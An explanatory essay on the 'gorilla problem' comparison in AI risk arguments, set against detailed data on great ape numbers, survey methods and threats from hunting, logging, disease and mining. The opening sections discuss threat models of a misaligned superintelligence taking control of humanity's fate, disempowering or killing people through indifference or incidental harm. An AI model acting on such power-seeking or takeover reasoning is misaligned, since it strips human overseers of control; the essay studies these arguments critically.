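# Why humans have not driven gorillas and chimpanzees extinct, and what this suggests about how more capable agents treat weaker ones

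## What is the comparison with great apes meant to show?

The great apes are gorillas, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Zoologists put humans in the same family, but in ordinary speech and in arguments about artificial intelligence the term excludes them. Chimpanzees and bonobos are humans' closest living relatives, followed by gorillas.

Wild apes live where human governments let them. People draw the park boundaries, grant the logging and mining concessions, and decide whether a poacher goes to prison. In nearly every legal system, an ape is either protected wildlife or property, and a human must bring any lawsuit on its behalf. Information Matters recounts that mountain gorillas almost died out in the 1980s, before conservation work brought their number back to around 1,000. The gorillas had no say in the human decisions behind either the decline or the recovery. This relation is a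 power asymmetry, meaning that one party can decide the other's fate but the other cannot do the same in return.

Humans could exterminate every species of great ape but have not. They have, however, killed large numbers of apes and taken much of the forest that the rest need. Some people who argue about advanced AI see this record as a warning about sharing a planet with something much cleverer. Others find it reassuring because the apes are still here.

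The AI in these arguments is a *superintelligence*, a system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual and practical tasks. *Letter from Utopia*, Andy Fitch's interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, starts from much the same definition. Nobody has built a superintelligence. The worry is that it might be *misaligned*, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers intended or that people would endorse. Misalignment requires neither malice nor consciousness. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines someone asking a very capable machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. The machine finds a catalyst that does this but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone suffocates. This would be *incidental harm*, which an agent causes while pursuing another aim, without wishing to hurt anybody.

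### Bostrom, Russell and Ngo

The earliest of the three well-known versions is Bostrom's, from *Superintelligence* (2014, paperback 2016). He writes that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans owe their dominant position to cleverer brains. If machines surpassed humans in general intelligence, they could become very powerful. The fate of humans would then depend on what the superintelligence did, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He adds that humans have one advantage, because they get to make the first move.

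Bostrom's sentence is about dependence and does not specify what the superintelligence would do with a species that depended on it. Retellings tend to supply an answer. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser (2014) interpreted it to mean that gorillas survive by human goodwill, and he contrasted the poaching of gorillas with efforts to preserve them. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reports that he sometimes compares the trajectories of humans and gorillas, with one species dominating the planet and the other close to annihilation. The Oxford Martin School (2014), announcing the book, replaced gorillas with "many animal species". This wording changes the comparison more than it may seem to, because many of the animals whose fate came to depend on humans are extinct.

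Russell gave the comparison its usual name, the *gorilla problem*. About ten million years ago, he writes, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally created the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He defines the problem as whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world that includes machines with substantially greater intelligence. By this definition, humans would have failed to solve the problem even if they lived on comfortably under the management of machines.

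He restated the argument more briefly in *If We Succeed* (2022). Intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species, and humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so they face the problem of retaining power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. By that definition, a gorilla in a well-guarded park has almost no power. Even if it gets everything it wants, it does so only for as long as the people around it want the same or do not mind.

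Richard Ngo gave the most careful version of the comparison in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that humans do.) His *second species argument* says that humans control the world more than any other species does because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs became better at those things and did not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. It would then "lose the ability to create a valuable and worthwhile future", though Ngo does not claim that it would die out. For this to happen, he thinks, the AIs would have to be not only more intelligent than humans but also autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals that conflict with human ones.

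### Two arguments and two questions

Put together, the three versions come to something like this:

1. Humans decide the fate of the great apes, and great apes cannot decide the fate of humans.
2. Humans owe this position mainly to their greater intelligence.
3. Humans will build AIs that exceed them in intelligence by a wide margin.
4. Some of those AIs will pursue large-scale goals of their own, and the goals will be misaligned.
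5. So, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that such AIs will come to decide the fate of humans.

The comparison with great apes supports only the first two premises, by making it plausible that an advantage in intelligence leads to an advantage in power. The rest of the argument depends on claims about how people train AI systems and what goals the training produces. In his conclusion, Ngo ranks his confidence in each claim, assuming the claims that come before it in the argument are true. He is most confident that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, and next most confident that misaligned agents of that kind would gain control. He is less confident that the AIs' goals would be misaligned, and least confident that the AIs would be agents with large-scale goals. He concedes that his reasoning about goals may rely too much on treating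 AIs like people.

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, called a chimpanzee version of the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Premise 2 therefore cannot rest on a ranking of species by intelligence alone, and what did give humans their position is open to dispute. His stronger objection is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, while humans will control much of the process that produces AIs. Russell grants this as well. In Edge's *Defining Intelligence* he invites people to imagine being a gorilla and to ask whether their ancestors should have produced humans, then says that the analogy is inexact because gorillas did not consciously design anybody. This difference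 affects how avoidable the outcome is, but it doesn't weaken the claim that a badly designed and far more capable agent would be hard to get back under control. Carlsmith evidently still finds the comparison useful, since in a later essay he concludes "That's scary" from the single premise that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans.

The reply is short. Humans dominate the apes about as completely as one species can dominate another, and there are still apes. In premises:

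1. Humans have long had the power to exterminate the great apes.
2. They have not exterminated them.
3. So the power to exterminate a weaker species does not always lead to its extermination.
4. A superintelligence with power over humans would treat them, in the respects that matter, as humans have treated great apes.
5. So such a superintelligence would probably leave humans alive.

Step 3 follows from the two premises before it and should be uncontroversial. It refutes the view that a stronger species always wipes out a weaker one, but it is a weak claim, because a single surviving species is enough to establish it. Any stronger conclusion depends on premise 4, which is about the motives and circumstances of a machine that does not exist. The choice of example is also suspect because of a *selection effect*, the bias that arises when only the surviving cases are available to point at. People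 can point to living gorillas because gorillas, unlike dodos, survived.

The two arguments are compatible, because one is about who holds control and the other is about what the controller does with it. A person can accept both and expect humans to survive at the discretion of machines, roughly as gorillas now survive at the discretion of humans. The reply depends on humans having this power over apes, because otherwise the apes' survival would not be evidence about the mercy of the powerful.

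Russell himself keeps the questions separate. In an interview with him, the journalist Danny Fortson doubted that a vastly superior AI would go on working happily for people, and reminded him that humans are the gorillas in this scenario. According to Fortson, Russell demurred and thought it a very human leap to assume that machines will act as people have acted towards lesser species. If he is right, the gorilla problem doesn't predict whether machines will be kind or cruel. His caution also weakens premise 4 of the reply.

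### Extinction, loss of control and bad treatment

People use "what happened to the gorillas" to refer to three different outcomes, which causes much of the confusion. *Extinction* means that no members of the species are left. *Loss of control over one's future* means that others decide major questions, such as where the species may live and in what numbers. *Bad treatment* means harm to individuals while they are alive.

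Great apes show that a species' survival, its control over its future, and its treatment are separate matters. No great ape species has gone extinct under human dominance so far, but all of them have lost control of their future, including mountain gorillas in patrolled parks. Their treatment still varies enormously. A gorilla in such a park may live much as its ancestors did, while a young chimpanzee whose mother was shot for meat may spend decades in a cage.

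The same combinations are possible for humans. Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that superintelligent machines could conceivably "subjugate or eliminate" the human race, which leaves open that people could be subjugated but survive. In an interview with CNN he described a gentler case from the film *Wall-E*, in which humanity lives on spaceships run by robots, and people become infantile and feeble because they have no reason to learn how anything works. Russell calls such dependence "another form of catastrophe", even though nobody in the story dies out and the robots keep everyone comfortable.

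Carlsmith treats disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate premises. His fifth premise is that power-seeking AI systems will permanently disempower more or less all of humanity, and his sixth is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He put the probability that all his premises are true by 2070 at about 5 percent in April 2021 and at more than 10 percent in May 2022. Both estimates include outcomes in which humanity loses its long-term potential but billions of people survive, so neither is the probability that everyone dies.

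The survival of the apes doesn't count against the fear that humans could permanently lose control to AI, because the apes are an example of such a loss. It does count somewhat against concluding that "AI would kill us all" directly from "AI would be to us as we are to gorillas". How much it counts depends on why the apes survived.

### Why the apes might have survived

One possible explanation for the apes' survival is *restraint*. People gave up things such as meat, timber or farmland for the apes' sake, or because a norm or law protected them. A second is *interest*. People kept apes alive because they gained from them, through tourism income or scientific knowledge. A third is that extermination was difficult or pointless. Apes lived in places that were hard to reach, the last few animals of a scattered population are the hardest to find, and few people stood to gain from killing every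 one.

These explanations can all be true at once, of different apes or in different decades, but they lead to different predictions. If apes survive because of human restraint, they should survive even where protecting them is expensive and nobody earns money from them, and a government should keep its logging ban when the price of timber rises. If they survive because people have an interest in keeping them, the apes that tourists visit should fare better than the ones they don't, and patrols should become less frequent once the visitors stop coming. If they survived because extermination was difficult or pointless, they should persist in swamps and on steep slopes, and decline soon after a road arrives, even if nobody's attitude toward apes has changed.

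Wildlife law in the countries where apes live mostly dates from the twentieth century, so it cannot explain why apes had survived until then. Older customs, such as local taboos on eating ape meat, might explain part of their survival, but researchers would have to look for them place by place.

Sympathy and self-interest are hardest to separate when one person's sympathy provides another's income. A visitor from far away pays a large fee to see gorillas because she cares about them, and the park authority protects the gorillas because she pays. The authority is acting out of self-interest, but it would lose this income if visitors stopped caring about gorillas.

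Each explanation also offers humans comfort only if an AI meets a certain condition. Restraint would protect humans only if the AI gave their survival some weight among its aims, or kept to a norm protecting them. The weight might be very small, which is *slight care*, as opposed to *indifference*, where human survival counts for nothing either way. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argues that indifference would be enough to kill us. Interest would protect humans only if the AI got something from living humans that it could not get more easily without them. If extermination is too difficult or pointless, humans are protected even without goodwill. This protected the apes while humans had few roads and guns and little use for the forest, but it would protect humans less as an AI became more capable and found more uses for the land and energy people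 depend on.

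## How many great apes are left, and what is killing them?

The latest estimates for each kind of great ape add up to roughly 900,000 in the wild. This total is uncertain because some of the estimates are more than ten years old, and most are based on counts of sleeping nests, since wild apes are hard to see.

CITES, the convention that regulates international trade in wildlife, distinguishes seven species: the chimpanzee, the bonobo, the eastern and western gorilla, and the Bornean, Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutan. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, classes all seven as Endangered or Critically Endangered. Chimpanzees and gorillas divide into subspecies, which have fared so differently that a single figure for a species can be misleading.

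*Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees* (Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues, 2018) gives the figures below for western lowland gorillas and central chimpanzees. *Changes in Grauer's gorilla (Gorilla beringei graueri) and other primate populations* (Plumptre, Kirkby and colleagues, 2021) gives a revised figure for Grauer's gorilla, which lives only in eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. Totals for the other three chimpanzee subspecies come from *Mapping suitable great ape habitat in and around the Lobéké National Park*. For mountain gorillas, Cross River gorillas and bonobos, the *Abundance Annex* to the book *State of the Apes* lists a population size range for each surveyed site. Nobody has a firm total for bonobos, so the table adds up the lower ends of the ranges for the six largest populations. The orangutan totals are commonly used rounded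 figures, based more on models than on field surveys.

| Great ape | Latest estimate | Date | Trend | Red List category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western lowland gorilla | 361,900 | 2013 | Falling 2.7% a year | Critically Endangered |
| Cross River gorilla | A few hundred at most | 2006–2021 | Falling | Critically Endangered |
| Grauer's gorilla | 6,800 | 2011–2019 | Well below the 1990s | Critically Endangered |
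| Mountain gorilla | About 1,000 | 2015–2018 | Rising | Endangered |
| Western chimpanzee | 52,800 | 2010s | Fell about 80% from 1990 to 2014 | Critically Endangered |
| Central chimpanzee | 128,800 | 2013 | No significant change from 2005 to 2013 | Endangered |
| Eastern chimpanzee | 181,000–256,000 | 2010s | Falling | Endangered |
| Nigeria–Cameroon chimpanzee | 6,000–9,000 | 2010s | Falling | Endangered |
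| Bonobo | At least 18,000 | 2005–2018 | Falling | Endangered |
| Bornean orangutan | About 105,000 | 2010s | Falling | Critically Endangered |
| Sumatran orangutan | About 14,000 | 2010s | Falling | Critically Endangered |
| Tapanuli orangutan | About 800 | 2010s | Falling | Critically Endangered |

The western lowland gorilla, with more than 360,000 animals, is in a worse category than the Nigeria–Cameroon chimpanzee, which has fewer than 10,000, because the category depends heavily on the speed of decline. A subspecies qualifies as Critically Endangered if it loses more than 80 percent of its numbers over three generations, which for gorillas is about sixty years. A loss of 2.7 percent a year comes to just over 80 percent in that time.

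Some publications still use older totals. *Human-Borne Pathogens*, a review of the diseases that people pass to apes, gives a total of 172,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees, while the four subspecies in the table add up to about 370,000 to 450,000. The population has not grown since the older estimate. The same review estimates that there were around one million chimpanzees at the start of the twentieth century, though nobody counted them at the time, and reports that they have since disappeared from Benin, Burkina Faso, Gambia and Togo.

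### From nests to numbers

A chimpanzee older than about three generally builds a nest to sleep in every night, according to *The relationship between the abundance of the Nigeria-Cameroon chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes ellioti)*. Gorillas build nests too, often on or near the ground. Survey teams therefore walk straight lines through the forest, called transects, and record each nest and its distance from the line. They miss more nests the farther away these are, and the rate at which sightings thin out with distance lets them estimate how many they missed. This gives a density of nests, which they then convert:

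apes per square kilometre = nests per square kilometre ÷ (nests one ape builds per day × days a nest lasts)

If a gorilla builds one nest a day and each nest lasts 106 days, 106 of its nests are standing at any moment. A survey team that finds about 21 nests per square kilometre can therefore estimate that there is about one gorilla for every five square kilometres. This estimate covers only weaned gorillas, because unweaned infants don't build their own nests.

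The last number in the formula, the time a nest takes to decay, causes most of the uncertainty. The figure of 106 days came from other sites in the Congo basin, not from the forests where Grauer's gorillas live. When Plumptre and colleagues timed 83 nests in the highlands of Kahuzi-Biega National Park, the average was 61 days. Using 61 days everywhere would have raised their gorilla estimate by 74 percent. They kept 106, partly because highland gorillas build with soft plants that rot quickly, and partly to keep their results comparable with those of the 1990s. Nests can also last much longer. *Population Status of Pan troglodytes verus in Lagoas de Cufada Natural Park* (Carvalho, Marques and Vicente, 2013) estimated 294 days for chimpanzee nests in Guinea-Bissau, with a very wide margin of error.

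It is uncertain how many Grauer's gorillas are left. Surveys in 1994 and 1995 put the number at 16,900. A war then killed an estimated five million people and left armed groups across the gorillas' range. For *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* (2016), Plumptre, Nixon and colleagues planned to survey 120 randomly chosen squares of forest, each five kilometres across, but could safely reach only 40. They added records from rangers' patrols and local volunteers, which brought the total to 1,061 squares. They used these to model where gorillas probably still lived, an area of 19,700 square kilometres. Multiplying that by an average density of 0.193 gorillas per square kilometre gave an estimate of 3,800, with 95 percent limits of 1,280 and 9,050.

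Five years later the estimate was 6,800. The team had surveyed 230 transects across Kahuzi-Biega and the neighbouring Oku Community Reserve, and estimated 5,252 gorillas in that region alone, more than the earlier total for the whole range. The density there was about 0.34 gorillas per square kilometre. Applied to the 19,700 square kilometres of the older map, that gives about 6,700, close to the published revision. The rise therefore came from a better density figure and did not require the population to have grown. According to the Wildlife Conservation Society's *New Study Offers Hope for Critically Endangered Gorillas*, the 2016 estimate lacked data from parts of the range because of fighting. In Salon's *An undercounted gorilla population yields hope for conservationists* (2021), Plumptre said the numbers "haven't declined as badly as feared".

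Even the new figure of 6,800 is uncertain. It is based on 194 gorilla nests found along 689 kilometres of walking, and an earlier manuscript of the same article put the regional total at 4,443. But 6,800 is well within the limits the team gave in 2016, and it is 60 percent below the figure from the 1990s, so the decline was real but smaller than the 77 percent first announced.

Estimates of the western chimpanzee population also rose, from about 35,000 to 52,800 within a few years. A population growing 3 percent a year would need about fourteen years to increase that much, and this one had been shrinking, so the rise is more likely due to better survey coverage.

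### How fast the populations are shrinking

A trend in ape numbers is easier to establish than a total. If researchers survey the same forest twice with the same method, an error in their estimate of how long nests last affects both surveys about equally and largely cancels out when they compare the two.

For *The Critically Endangered western chimpanzee declines by 80%* (2017), Kühl, Sop and colleagues searched a database of ape surveys for places in West Africa with nest counts from two different years. They found 20, home to about 25,000 chimpanzees. A single statistical model for all 20 failed because most transects had no nests and a few had a great many, so they estimated the change at each site and averaged the results. Nest encounters had fallen by about 6 percent a year, or 80.2 percent from 1990 to 2014. (A rate of exactly 6 percent would give a 77 percent decline, so the unrounded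 rate must be nearer 6.5.) Over roughly the same period, the subspecies' known range shrank by a fifth.

Some of the data are thin. In five forest reserves in Côte d'Ivoire, the estimates fell from between 14 and 356 chimpanzees in 1990 to zero in 2007, but each survey covered only 9 to 12 kilometres of transects, too little to rule out a few survivors. The overall rate of decline also depends on how one averages the sites. A single site, the Fouta Djallon highlands of Guinea, held about 17,700 of the chimpanzees, while a small forest that loses its last hundred animals has a high rate of decline but hardly changes the total. Still, it is hard to doubt that numbers fell, since Kühl and colleagues found a statistically significant decline at 12 of the 20 sites.

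Farther east, Peter Walsh and colleagues reported in 2003 that ape numbers in Gabon had fallen by more than half between 1983 and 2000, mainly because of commercial hunting, with Ebola a close second. Until then, researchers had long thought apes were comparatively safe in the forests from southern Cameroon to the Republic of Congo. Strindberg and her colleagues later covered the whole region. Their teams worked at 59 sites in five countries between 2003 and 2013 and walked more than 8,700 kilometres, according to iDiv (2018), a German biodiversity research centre. The researchers modelled how ape density varied with roads, guards, forest height and other conditions, then used the model to estimate ape numbers in the forest between the sites. Earlier estimates had left out that land, so the new figure for gorillas was far above the old range of 150,000 to 250,000.

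The same model gives a 2005 population of 449,300 western lowland gorillas, so the population fell by about 87,000 in eight years, or about 11,000 a year. If it has kept shrinking by 2.7 percent a year since 2013, about 250,000 remain in 2026. Strindberg and colleagues detected no significant change in the number of central chimpanzees, although they think it unlikely that the population was really stable.

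### Hunting

National laws and international conventions forbid killing or capturing great apes anywhere they live, but people still hunt them. Ordaz-Nemeth and Mizero Bazina (2026), in *The APES Atlas*, summarised reports from 70 gorilla sites for 2015 to 2025 and found that hunting was the most widespread threat, followed by logging, agriculture and mining. This ranking is based on how many sites reported each threat, so it doesn't show what share of deaths each one caused. Nobody has a record of how most wild apes die, so the evidence that hunting has reduced their numbers comes largely from where apes are missing.

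Where there are no guards, gorillas are scarcer near roads. The model by Strindberg's team predicts 55 percent more gorilla nests at 25 kilometres from a road than at half a kilometre, because hunters spend time and money on every kilometre they walk. With guards present, the pattern reverses, because gorillas gather at the roadside to eat the herbs that grow where road builders have opened the canopy. The model even predicts 52 percent fewer nests in an unguarded forest 25 kilometres from any road than in a guarded one right beside a road. Part of that gap may exist because governments put parks and guards where gorillas were already plentiful. But hunting explains why gorillas are scarcer near roads in unguarded forests and more common near them in guarded ones, and the placement of parks would not.

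The hunters want meat. Many city dwellers in the region like the taste of wild meat, attach cultural value to it and pay extra for it, so hunters, traders and buyers all gain when a gorilla is killed. In eastern Congo the customers were often soldiers and miners in remote camps who had little else to eat. Gorillas are vulnerable to this trade because a hunter can get a great deal of meat with one cartridge and the animals are easy to find and shoot. They move in groups on the ground and leave trails that are easy to follow, and when hunters approach, the silverback (the adult male) tends to stand and threaten them instead of fleeing. If he dies, the group may break up, and another male may then kill its infants.

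Chimpanzees in the same forests scatter into small parties and slip away quietly. In the region that Plumptre's team surveyed, gorillas had declined sharply since the mid-1990s, but chimpanzee numbers did not differ significantly. Anyone trying to rid the forest of apes would have had to pursue the chimpanzees too. Other primates had also declined, including a red colobus monkey that surveyors had found fairly common in the 1990s. This time the teams heard one call and saw no animals. It looks like people were hunting whatever was worth the ammunition.

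Taboos against eating apes help protect them. Along a strip of coastal Gabon and neighbouring Congo, people do not eat chimpanzees, and the model predicts 61 to 88 percent more chimpanzee nests there than in otherwise similar places where people do. Loggers have been through most of that forest several times, yet chimpanzees live wherever trees remain. Such taboos cover only about 5 percent of the central chimpanzee's range and about 1 percent of the gorilla's. In West Africa they are weakening, according to Kühl and colleagues, as traditions change, other game runs out and people with different beliefs move in.

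The same researchers report that people in West Africa also kill chimpanzees in retribution for damaged crops, and occasionally to capture and sell the infants. Farmers come closest to wanting apes gone, but they want them out of their fields, and traders need a supply of infants. Hunters intend to kill individual animals, but the disappearance of the population is incidental harm, since they gain nothing from it and lose a source of meat.

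### Forest loss and logging

Farmers and companies harm apes mostly without encountering them, by clearing forest for food crops, oil palm or rubber and by cutting timber. They would do the same if no apes lived there. CITES names habitat loss, along with poaching and disease, as a threat to the great apes of both Africa and Asia.

Clearing forest affects great apes very differently from logging it, because plantation companies fell all the trees and no great ape can live on what is left. Such clearing has been rare so far in the western lowland gorilla's range. At the time of the 2018 study, governments had allocated less than 1 percent of that range to oil palm, partly because much of the soil is only moderately suitable. The authors warn that plantations could spread quickly if prices changed. Small farms spread more slowly around villages, often onto land that people have cleared before.

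Logging companies usually take selected trees and leave the rest standing, and they hold concessions over about half of the range that gorillas and chimpanzees share in the region. Gorillas cope with this fairly well because the herbs they eat sprout in the gaps. Chimpanzees depend more on fruit trees and nest high in the canopy, and earlier fieldwork found far fewer of them in logged forest than in unlogged forest, even where nobody hunted. Companies also return every 30 or 40 years, too soon for the trees that apes feed on to grow back.

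Logging roads harm gorillas more than the felling of trees does, because they let hunters drive into forest that used to be several days' walk away. Where a company closes its roads and pays for guards, gorillas can do as well as in a park. About 21 percent of western lowland gorillas live in logging concessions certified by the Forest Stewardship Council, an organisation that sets standards for responsible logging, and all of these concessions employ guards. A single concession in northern Congo held a fifth of the subspecies. The company there makes its money from timber, and the gorillas' survival depends on it spending a modest amount extra to protect them.

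### Disease

Ebola, which also kills people, has killed apes on a scale that hunters would struggle to match. The worst outbreaks killed 90 to 95 percent of the gorillas and chimpanzees in an area. The model by Strindberg and colleagues predicts 75 percent fewer gorilla nests where an outbreak was suspected in the previous twenty years than in comparable places where none was. Places with suspected outbreaks made up about 8 percent of the gorillas' range.

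The diagnosis is less certain than these figures suggest. *Spatial and Temporal Dynamics of a Mortality Event* notes that investigators have usually not established what caused the mass deaths in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. The die-offs were fast and struck where apes were dense, which points to a highly lethal infection, and Ebola is the leading candidate.

Nobody benefits from an outbreak, and people can catch Ebola from handling or eating infected apes. People are less responsible for outbreaks than for shootings, though they do pass some of their own infections to apes. Mountain gorillas are especially exposed because they are surrounded by dense human settlement and visited by tourists. Humans also affect whether ape populations recover after an outbreak. Strindberg's team found no significant sign of recovery in the areas that Ebola had hit, but other researchers detected growth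 within ten to twenty years at some sites where patrols kept poachers out. A full recovery could take 75 to 131 years even if nobody hunted.

### Mining

Mines affect apes differently depending on who digs. In eastern Congo most miners use hand tools to dig for minerals such as coltan, an ore used in electronic devices. They work in small camps, often under the control of a militia or soldiers. *Reconsidering priorities for forest conservation when considering the threats of mining* draws on a map of more than 2,400 mining sites in the region. Local people sell bushmeat to the miners, so much of the harm comes from hunting in places where few hunters would otherwise go. In the lowlands, Plumptre's team found that the density of Grauer's gorilla nests rose with distance from a mine, up to about seven kilometres.

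The effect of industrial mining on ape numbers is less well documented, mostly because few people have studied it. Junker and colleagues (2024), in *Threat of mining to African great apes*, overlaid a map of industrial mining projects on a map of ape density and concluded that up to a third of Africa's great apes face risks from mining. They found no ape survey data for 97 percent of the mining areas. According to Re:wild's *New research shows more than one-third of Africa’s great apes face risks*, the researchers drew two zones around working and planned mines in 17 countries, one of 10 kilometres for direct effects, such as lost habitat, noise and light, and a wider one of 50 kilometres. Nearly 180,000 apes fell inside these zones. In Guinea, the mines could affect as many as 83 percent of the chimpanzees, according to EcoWatch's *Africa’s ‘Mining Boom’ Threatens More Than a Third of Its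 Great Apes*.

These figures count all apes living near mines, including mines that have not opened yet. An ape 45 kilometres from a pit may be unaffected, or it may encounter hunters who use the new road. The share of a third is also questionable. It implies that Africa has about 540,000 apes, but the African rows of the table above add up to more than 750,000, which would make 180,000 less than a quarter.

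The chain of people who benefit is longest for mining, running from the digger and the militia or mining company to whoever buys a phone or an electric car. Few of the buyers have heard of Grauer's gorilla. Most of those who have would be sorry to lose it, but that doesn't reduce the demand for meat in the mining camps.

### How few deaths it takes

Great apes start breeding late and leave years between births, so a population has few animals to spare. Take 1,000 apes that could grow by 3 percent a year if nobody hunted them. They gain 30 a year. Hunters who kill 30 a year leave the population level. Suppose they kill 50. After one year 980 apes remain, which can add only 29, and the hunters again take 50. Each year the shortfall grows:

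next year's number = 1.03 × this year's number − 50

About 770 apes are left after ten years, 460 after twenty, and fewer than 50 after thirty. Hunters kill the last one the following year. The population would have stayed stable if all the hunters in the area had together killed 20 fewer apes a year, which is less than one every two weeks. None of the hunters needs to intend the extinction, and few would be able to notice it happening.

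The growth rate of 3 percent is a reasonable assumption. If Ebola kills nine in ten apes and the population needs at least 75 years to recover, it grows by at most about 3 percent a year.

The assumption that hunters always take 50 is more doubtful, because hunters find fewer apes as apes become rare. If they killed 5 percent each year instead of a fixed number, the population would shrink by about 2 percent a year, halve in roughly 34 years and survive long after that. Which version is closer to the truth depends on what the hunters want. Hunters who want only apes give up once the search costs more than the meat is worth. Hunters who will take any sizeable animal keep going into the forest for antelope and monkeys, and shoot the last apes when they happen to meet them.

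Some local populations have disappeared. The *Abundance Annex* records chimpanzees as gone from four forest reserves in Uganda and three in Nigeria, and both gorillas and chimpanzees as gone from the Balala forest in eastern Congo. A species with a large range can lose many local populations without going extinct. If western lowland gorillas kept declining at 2.7 percent a year, their number would halve about every 25 years, but some 23,000 would still be alive a century after the 2013 estimate.

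## Why did great apes survive when many other species did not?

Great apes breed so slowly that hunters who take slightly too many can empty a forest within decades, and almost no law stopped them until the twentieth century. People had already lived alongside apes for hundreds of thousands of years when the Belgian colonial government created one of Africa's first national parks in 1925, partly to protect mountain gorillas. The apes may have survived that long because their forests were remote, few people lived there, tropical diseases kept human numbers down, weapons were weak, or people and apes rarely competed for food and land. African animals may also have had time to adapt to human hunters.

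### Orangutans before protection

The best evidence comes from Borneo, where nineteenth-century collectors kept records of the orangutans they shot. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace collected 29 in 1855, and the zoologist Emil Selenka collected about 400 between 1892 and 1895. *Declining Orangutan Encounter Rates from Wallace to the Present* (Meijaard, Welsh et al., 2010) compares such records with modern surveys of lightly disturbed forest, covering 77 expeditions in total. Hunters seldom recorded finding nothing, so the main analysis includes only expeditions that met at least one orangutan. The expected encounter rate on these expeditions fell from about one orangutan every two days in 1850 to one every thirteen days in 2005.

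Some of that drop is due to a change in survey method, because modern surveyors mostly look for nests. In nine recent surveys, teams walked quietly and looked for orangutans instead. They met 0.18 a day, about twice the overall modern rate but only a third of the old one. The decline seems to have begun long before large-scale logging, so Meijaard and colleagues think hunting is the most likely cause.

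Orangutans had been plentiful in the swamp forests where the collectors worked because hardly anyone lived there until the nineteenth century, when people began taking timber and other forest products to sell. Fear of head-hunters also kept hunters close to home. When colonial governments suppressed head-hunting, hunters could travel farther, and the Sumatran rhinoceros soon disappeared from much of the island. In the dry uplands, where nomadic people hunted over large areas, orangutans had vanished from many places before any naturalist arrived, though their teeth remain in caves near forest that would still suit them.

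Meijaard and colleagues cite population models in which orangutans eventually die out if hunting kills more than 1 percent of adults a year on top of other deaths. Suppose a camp of 25 people hunts over 250 square kilometres of forest, with one orangutan per square kilometre, half of them adults. One percent of the 125 adults is 1.25, so killing two a year would eventually exterminate the orangutans. Even at this very low density of ten people per hundred square kilometres, orangutans would have survived only if people mostly ate something else or had a taboo against killing apes. In the Malaysian state of Sabah, orangutans are missing from most of the west, where people hunted them for meat and medicine. They are common in the eastern forests, which are either uninhabited or home to peoples with no tradition of hunting primates.

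Over a longer period, orangutans did badly. *Rewilding the tropics, and other conservation translocations strategies* describes a range that once stretched from southern China to Java, but the records from the last 11,700 years come only from Borneo and Sumatra. Spehar, Sheil and colleagues (2018), in *Orangutans venture out of the rainforest and into the Anthropocene*, argue that people have influenced the distribution and numbers of orangutans for at least 70,000 years. In an account for the University of Wisconsin Oshkosh, the researchers link a steep decline around 20,000 years ago to better hunting weapons and write that ancient humans "nearly wiped out the orangutan". But the last ice age was at its coldest around then, so the date alone doesn't show whether hunting or climate caused the decline. *Effective Population Size Dynamics and the Demographic Collapse of Bornean Orang-Utans*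 links a later decline to the arrival of the first farmers, also without ruling out climate.

*Morphometric characterization of Holocene mandibles expands the ecological baseline* (Turvey, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *refugee species* for animals that survive only in places where people seldom go. Such places may be poor habitat. The Tapanuli orangutan now lives mostly in highlands, and *The historical range and drivers of decline of the Tapanuli orangutan* raises the possibility that it lives there because it lost the lowlands.

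### What could have protected gorillas and chimpanzees

Nobody has comparable records for the African apes. Western scientists first described the gorilla in 1847, and researchers know almost nothing about the earlier history of apes in these forests, so they can test the proposed causes only indirectly.

Forest alone did not keep people out. *Late Pleistocene human paleoecology in the highland savanna ecosystem* lists evidence from Africa, Asia and New Guinea that some hunter-gatherers have lived in rainforest without farmed food or specialised tools for at least 45,000 years. Archaeologists used to think this was impossible because rainforest offered too little starch and fat. Forest does support far fewer hunter-gatherers than the same area of farmland supports farmers, so remoteness probably helped apes mostly by keeping the number of hunters low.

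Disease would also have kept the number of people in the forest small. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, mention that people may have carried more parasites and infections in regions where humans and their ancestors had lived longest, since the parasites had evolved along with them. Malaria kills young children, and tsetse flies carry sleeping sickness, which kills people, and another disease that kills cattle. An epidemic of sleeping sickness in Uganda in the early 1900s killed about a quarter of a million people, and colonial officials moved survivors away from the shore of Lake Victoria. Disease can therefore empty land of people, but how many apes it saved is unknown, and its effect is hard to separate from the other limits on the human population.

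Weak weapons do not fully explain why great apes survived. Archaeologists have found wooden spears that are 300,000 to 400,000 years old, and *Terminal ballistic analysis of impact fractures reveals the use of spearthrower* mentions a site in Germany where fragments of Neanderthal spears lay with the remains of a forest elephant. People who could kill an elephant could kill a gorilla. But until guns removed the danger, hunters may have avoided gorillas because approaching a silverback with a spear meant risking their lives for meat they could get more safely from an antelope.

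Even skilled hunters do not necessarily drive primates extinct. At Fa-Hien Lena, a cave in Sri Lanka, people ate monkeys and giant squirrels from about 45,000 to 4,000 years ago, and *Specialized rainforest hunting by Homo sapiens ~45,000 years ago* interprets this as evidence that they hunted sustainably. Apes would have been less able to withstand such hunting because they breed much more slowly than monkeys.

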